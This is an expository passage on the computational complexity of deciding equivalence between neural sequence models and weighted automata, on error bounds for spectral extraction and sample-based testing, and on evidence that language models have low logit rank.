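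Such long strings can have short descriptions. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, write repeated parts as a word and a binary number of repetitions, so 65,536 a's take only a few characters. For the part of C-RASP that corresponds to fixed-precision transformers, they show that any two inequivalent programs differ on some string whose compressed form has length polynomial in the size of the programs. The number of strings we have to check therefore falls from doubly exponential to exponential in that size. But the known translation from a transformer can produce an exponentially larger program, so the bound is less useful if we start from a transformer's weights.

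### How attention and precision affect the difficulty

Another common simplification is to let attention select only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over all positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that equivalence between two such transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

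The proof uses transformers that check enormous counters. The string is divided into rows of 2^N cells, and each cell has an N-bit address. The transformer attends to the previous cell to check that the address has increased by 1, and to the most recent cell with the same address to compare the current cell with the one in the row before. Each row can hold one binary number with 2^N digits, and the transformer can require each number to be 1 more than the last. For N = 10, the full count takes about 10³⁰⁸ rows, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with N. A finite automaton that accepts the same strings must have at least as many states as there are rows, so no automaton small enough to inspect can be exactly equivalent to such a transformer.

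Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study state space models, a newer kind of recurrent network. In each layer, the current input determines a matrix that multiplies the hidden vector and a second vector that is added to the result. A single layer with a linear output is therefore a weighted automaton with one extra state for the additions, and the basis method applies to it. But real models also apply nonlinear functions to each layer's output, and these make it undecidable whether the model accepts at least one string. The proof uses two-counter machines, like the undecidability proof for min-plus automata by Almagor and colleagues. The hidden vector stores the counters, and the nonlinear functions check whether they are zero.

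In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a transformer that receives the position of each symbol accepts any string. They prove that the problem is undecidable for attention that averages only the positions with the highest score, even if the number of bits used for each value grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. With a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable, because one can shorten any very long accepted string by cutting out parts that do not affect the result. For strings of at most m letters, the problem is NP-complete if m is written as m separate marks and NEXPTIME-complete if m is written in binary. NEXPTIME consists of the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time.

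The following table shows how hard it is to decide whether a network is equivalent to an automaton that rejects every string.

| Network | Precision unlimited or growing with the string | Fixed number of bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network with ReLU units | undecidable | polynomial memory |
| State space model with diagonal matrices | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer that averages over positions | undecidable | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary position encodings |
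| Transformer that selects one position | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

These are worst-case results, and a program may still decide equivalence for particular networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, all on robustness to small changes in the input. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) translates the equivalence of two C-RASP programs into a property of a program in Lustre, a language for systems that process a stream of inputs. If a verification tool proves the property, the two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. Because equivalence is undecidable for C-RASP, no such tool can give an answer for every pair.

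## What error bounds can be proved without opening the network?

Undecidability rules out an exact test for general networks, but a bound on the error may still be possible. If the network is a language model, we can use the probabilities of the strings we have tried to calculate how much probability is left for all the others. That is often enough to bound the network's distance from an automaton without looking at its weights.

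### Networks over one letter

Lacroce and colleagues use this idea to build an automaton for a network over a one-letter alphabet. They query the network for the probabilities of all strings of up to n letters and enter them in a Hankel matrix, with zeros for longer strings. This truncated matrix, Hₙ, has finite rank, so the theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein gives its best rank-k approximation. The first few entries of that approximation determine a k-state automaton.

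Let H be the network's full Hankel matrix, G the automaton's, and u the unseen probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the n + 1 probabilities. The error then satisfies

σₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖H − G‖ ≤ σₖ₊₁ + 2u,

where the bars denote the spectral norm and σₖ₊₁ is a singular value of H. The left side is the limit that Eckart and Young's theorem sets for every k-state automaton.

The right side follows from a bound on the norm of H − Hₙ. This matrix contains only unseen values, and no row sums to more than u, so its norm is at most u. The distance from Hₙ to G is the (k+1)th singular value of Hₙ. Changing a matrix by an amount of norm u moves each singular value by at most u, so this distance is at most σₖ₊₁ + u. Replacing Hₙ with H adds at most another u to the distance.

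For a network that computes A, setting n = 10 gives u = 1/2048. The rank is 1, so σ₂ is 0, and 11 queries give a one-state automaton with an error of at most about 0.001. For a network that computes the even mixture of A and B, u is about 0.00025 and σ₂ is 0.0071. The method's one-state automaton is at most 0.0076 from the network, and no one-state automaton can be closer than 0.0071.

With a real network we do not know σₖ₊₁. But the first step of the proof bounds the automaton's error by the (k+1)th singular value of Hₙ plus u, which we can compute from the queries alone. No k-state automaton can have an error below that singular value minus u, so none can improve on this one by more than 2u.

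The bound assumes that the network is consistent. If the network can run forever, u includes the probability that it does, so the bound is still true but stops improving. In the earlier example, which runs forever with probability 1/2, u never falls below 1/2.

Lacroce and colleagues also assume that σₖ and σₖ₊₁ differ. This fails for a network that always generates the string a, because the network's first two singular values are both 1. The inequality holds without this assumption, which only ensures that the automata converge to a single best one as n grows. They argue that networks trained from random starting weights almost never have such ties. For other cases, they propose adding a little random noise to the matrix, which increases the error by at most twice the norm of the noise.

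The theorem is most useful for constructing an automaton and proving that it is nearly the best of its size. To check a probabilistic automaton we already have, it is better to use the same n + 1 queries to approximate the total variation distance.

The number of queries we need depends on how fast the probabilities shrink as strings get longer. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) uses Harold Widom's classical result for Hankel matrices whose entries shrink like a power of the length. Their singular values fall quickly, roughly like e^(−c√k) for some constant c, but the total probability of the strings we haven't queried falls slowly. If aⁿ has a probability proportional to 1/(n + 1)², the strings of more than 1,000 letters still have a total probability of 0.0006, and reducing this by a factor of 10 takes 10 times as many queries. A small automaton may therefore be very close to such a network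 long before we have made enough queries to prove it.

With more than one letter, no method is known for constructing the best automaton, but part of the bound still holds. The distance from any automaton X of finite norm to the network is at most its distance from Hₙ plus u. Gramians give the distance from Hₙ, because Hₙ is itself the Hankel matrix of an automaton. There is also a lower bound: the (k+1)th singular value of any finite block of H is at most σₖ₊₁, so no k-state automaton can be closer to the network than the block's singular value. The obstacle is the number of strings, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ with two letters and n = 50.

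### From a transformer to a recurrent network

Agarwal and colleagues allow any alphabet but consider only one-layer transformers. Their first theorem concerns the attention output at the last position, which is a weighted average of value vectors. Each token's value vector has a weight proportional to e^s, where the score s is the product of the last position's query and that token's key.

A recurrent network can compute this average with a state (g, f). The number g is the logarithm of the sum of the weights so far, and f is a vector. When a token with score s and value v arrives, the new g is log(e^g + e^s), and the new f is

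(e^s v + e^g f) / (e^g + e^s).

The paper then divides the final f by e^g, but f is already the average, so this division should be left out. If two tokens have score 0 and values 1 and 3, f is 2 after the second token, which is the correct output, and the division would turn it into 1.

A more serious problem is that every score depends on the last token's query. A recurrent network would need the last token before processing the first, but under the paper's definition its starting vector and update rule cannot depend on later symbols.

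Keeping a separate pair (g, f) for every possible last token repairs the proof. The paper's transformers have no positional information, so a token's query depends only on the token, and there are only as many queries as tokens. The network updates all the pairs at each step and outputs the f for the token it has just read. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 entries, the state holds about 50 million numbers. One more number can store the running product of next-token probabilities, which a language model needs but the paper's construction leaves out.

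The repair does not extend to most real transformers. If queries also depend on position, the number of pairs grows with the context length. In a second layer, the query depends on the first layer's output, which can differ for every prefix.

### From the recurrent network to an automaton

The recurrent network is nonlinear, so in general a weighted automaton can only approximate it. The same is true of some transformers. Suppose a transformer over a and b gives every token the same attention score, and the values of a and b are 1 and 0. Its output is the share of a's in the string, which is 1/(i + j + 1) for the prefix bⁱ followed by the suffix bʲa. With a row for each i and a column for each j, these outputs form the Hilbert matrix, which has infinite rank, so no weighted automaton computes this average exactly. But the singular values of the matrix's top-left 3 × 3 block are 1.408, 0.122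 and 0.003, so automata with few states may approximate the average well on short strings.

Agarwal and colleagues use spectral extraction for this step, taking all strings of up to L tokens as prefixes and suffixes. Their second theorem has three parts.

- If the Hankel block has rank r, the extracted r-state automaton agrees with the network on all strings of up to L tokens.
- If a matrix of rank r is within η of the block in spectral norm, the error on each of these strings is at most Cη, where C is an unspecified polynomial in L, r and the size of the alphabet.
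- The L1 distance between the automaton and a target distribution is at most the network's distance from that target, plus γ + 2δ. Here γ is the total difference between automaton and network on strings of up to L tokens, and δ is the target's probability for longer strings.

The first two parts need another condition. Suppose a network assigns the same values as A to the empty string, a and aa, but assigns 0 to aaa and 1/8 to aaaa. For L = 1, the block has the rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/8), so its rank is 1 and η is 0. To find the transition weight, the method uses a second block with an extra a between prefix and suffix, which contains the value of aaa. The resulting weight is 0.48 instead of 0.5, so the automaton assigns 0.24 to a, while the network assigns it 0.25. Recovery is exact if the block has the same rank as the infinite Hankel matrix, but finitely many queries cannot establish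 this for an arbitrary network.

The third part omits the automaton's values on long strings. The proof allows an automaton that gives every string the value 1/2. Suppose the network and the target both give probability 1/2 to the empty string and 1/2 to the string a. For L = 1, γ and δ are then both 0, but the automaton's L1 distance from both is infinite.

We can correct this by adding the automaton's tail, meaning the sum of its values on all longer strings. Let M be the sum of the automaton's transition matrices. For automata with non-negative weights and no useless states, Agarwal and Thakkar prove that the sum over all strings is finite exactly when the spectral radius of M is below 1. The summation formula that we used for the L2 distance then gives the tail if we apply it from token L + 1 onwards:

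αM^(L+1)(I − M)⁻¹β.

Spectral extraction often produces negative weights. We can then replace every weight with its absolute value, and the formula gives an upper bound on the tail if the new spectral radius is still below 1. If the target is the network itself, the L1 distance is at most γ + δ plus this tail.

We still have to find γ by comparing the two models on every string of up to L tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and L = 3, there are about 10¹⁴ such strings, and the Hankel block has about 10²⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not implement or evaluate the method on real transformers. They suggest looking for randomised algorithms that avoid the full matrix, or exploiting regularities in attention patterns.

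### Testing with samples

The paper's second method needs only strings sampled from the model, so it would work even if a provider returned text without probabilities. We choose a reference automaton with non-negative weights that defines a distribution, and test whether the model's distribution is close to it. The stated guarantee is that, with high probability, the test accepts if the L1 distance between the two distributions is below ε and rejects if it is above ε.

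No finite number of samples lets a test accept with 95% probability when the distance is just below ε and with only 5% probability when it is just above. Suppose the model's output is a single coin toss that lands heads with probability p. For a fixed number of samples, the probability that a test accepts is a polynomial in p, even if the test uses random numbers. A polynomial is continuous, so it cannot jump from 95% to 5% as the distance crosses ε.

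A workable test needs a gap. It must accept if the distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂, and it may give either answer in between. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determine how many samples this takes for distributions over m outcomes. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the number is

√m/ε₂² + (m/log m) × max(r, r²), with r = ε₁/ε₂².

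With m = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ (the number of three-token strings) and ε₂ = 0.1, the first term is about a billion, and it is the only term when ε₁ = 0. When ε₁ = 0.05, the second term dominates and the total is about 10¹⁴.

The test that needs fewer samples is only required to accept models that match the reference exactly, which an extracted automaton almost never does. Canonne and colleagues show that the test can allow some tolerance without needing more samples, but in this example the tolerance is only about 0.00000009. They note that statisticians have long made a similar criticism of tests of exact equality, because nobody knows a real distribution precisely.

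Their result applies to a finite set of outcomes, but an automaton can generate infinitely many strings, so we merge all strings longer than L letters into one outcome. If the automaton gives these strings a total probability of τ, merging reduces the L1 distance by at most 2τ and never increases it. To separate models within ε₁ of the automaton from those at least ε₂ away, we can therefore run the finite test with thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ − 2τ. For example, with τ = 0.01, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 separate models within 0.05 of the automaton from those at least 0.12 away. Agarwal and colleagues instead test the short strings separately. In their proof, they infer from a total distance below ε that the distance on short strings is below ε/3, which does not follow.

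The formula for L also needs correcting. To make the tail smaller than ξ, the paper sets L by multiplying the number of states by log ξ / log(1 − ρ), rounded up, where ρ is the spectral radius. Consider a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.99. For ξ = 0.01, the formula gives L = 1, but 98% of the automaton's strings have more than one letter. If ρ instead stands for 1 minus the spectral radius, the formula gives L = 459. The exact tail is 0.99^(L+1), which first falls below 1% at L = 458. Computing the tail directly is safer than using either version of the formula.

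If such an automaton has two letters, there are about 10¹³⁸ strings of up to 459 letters. The number of samples need not be that large, because Canonne and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the reference distribution. This bound leaves out the least likely outcomes, up to a small total probability, so an automaton that puts most of its probability on a few strings needs far fewer samples. But if an automaton chooses between two equally likely symbols at each of 100 steps, even the test for exact equality takes about 10¹⁷ samples for ε₂ = 0.1.

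Far fewer samples are enough if the network also reports the probability of each string. Let P(w) be the network's probability for w and Q(w) the automaton's. If both define probability distributions, their total variation distance is the average of

max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w))

over strings w drawn from the network. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so about 26,500 strings are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the size of the alphabet or the length of the strings. The enormous sample sizes above are therefore the price of seeing only text.

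### Are language models nearly low rank?

These methods can be used to assess how good a particular automaton is. Whether any small automaton can be good depends on how close the network's Hankel matrix is to one of low rank. The best evidence for large language models concerns a related matrix of logits. Here, a token's logit is its log probability minus the mean log probability over all tokens.

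In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the continuation. They compute blocks of this matrix with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, mostly using the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. The models include OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Mamba-1.4b, a state space model.

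In each trained model, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α usually slightly above 1/2 (about 0.536 for OLMo-7b). When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix is, whereas below 1/2 the rank must grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b has an α of only 0.374, so the faster decay comes from training.

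The fitted exponent, α = 0.536, is only slightly above the threshold. At this value, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation falls like r^(−0.036), so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 230 million. Golowich and colleagues expect the same power law to hold for the full matrix, which has a row for every possible text. But they report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow, so it could end up below the threshold.

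Part of this structure may come from language itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) measures how often each token follows given contexts in the training text. A logit matrix of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fits these frequencies better than the trained models do. The comparison covers only the next token, and the paper does not establish whether the fit holds with more contexts.

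Golowich and colleagues also test whether the linear relations between rows can be used to continue a prompt. They express the target prompt's row as a combination of the rows of 40,000 other histories. Finding the coefficients required querying the model on the target prompt, but to continue the prompt, they query it on the other histories and combine the logits with the same coefficients. Over 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities are closer to the model's own than those of the same model limited to five tokens of context. This holds even when the histories are scrambled text, although the match is less close. The basis method also replaces a string's vector with a linear combination of others, but there the relation is exact.

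### Low logit rank and small automata

A low logit rank does not imply a small weighted automaton. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model of texts of fixed length has logit rank at most d exactly when its predictions can be computed from a state of d numbers in the following way. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix, as in a weighted automaton, though the matrices may change with position. But the next-token probabilities come from a softmax, which exponentiates linear functions of the state and rescales the results to sum to one.

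Applying a softmax to a logit matrix of low rank can produce probabilities whose Hankel matrix has infinite rank. Suppose that a model over the single letter a, after n letters, continues rather than stops with odds of 1 to 2ⁿ. Its logits are proportional to n, so the logit matrix has rank 2. The strings of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 2/15 and 4/135. As the length grows, the probabilities shrink faster than any geometric sequence but never reach zero, so their Hankel matrix has infinite rank.

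The logit matrix can also have infinite rank when the Hankel matrix has finite rank. The earlier two-state automaton with a choice between two loops has a Hankel matrix of rank 2. Its odds of stopping after n letters are (3 + 4/2ⁿ)/(2 + 1/2ⁿ). The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of infinitely many different geometric sequences, so the logit matrix has infinite rank. As *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) points out, taking the logarithm of each entry can change the rank of even a 2-by-2 matrix. For example, the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) are proportional, but their base-2 logarithms, (0, 1) and (1, 2), are not.

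Some automata methods still apply to models with low logit rank. If the matrices are the same at every position, each token's logit is the string function of a weighted automaton. Two such models give the same next-token probabilities exactly when all their logits agree, so the basis method can decide whether they are equivalent if the weights are rational.

A bound on the logit errors also gives a bound on the total variation distance. Golowich and colleagues show that the relative entropy of one next-token prediction is at most half the sum of the squared logit errors. If this sum averages s per token on texts drawn from the network, the relative entropy for texts of T tokens is at most sT/2, and the total variation distance is at most √(sT)/2. With s = 0.0001 and T = 100, the distance is at most 0.05. The published measurements do not give s, because they pair histories with continuations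 from other texts.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns a model by querying its logits. It guarantees a small total variation distance between the learned model and the original if the error of the best rank-d approximation falls like a sufficiently high power of 1/d. In OLMo2-1b, the average error falls only like d^(−0.1) for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, halving the error would require a rank about 1,000 times as large. Golowich, Liu and Shetty acknowledge that their theorem needs a faster decline.

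They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the learned model produced readable sentences. But a general linear update of 4,000 numbers takes a separate matrix for each token, and each matrix would have 16 million entries, about twice the number of parameters in the whole network.
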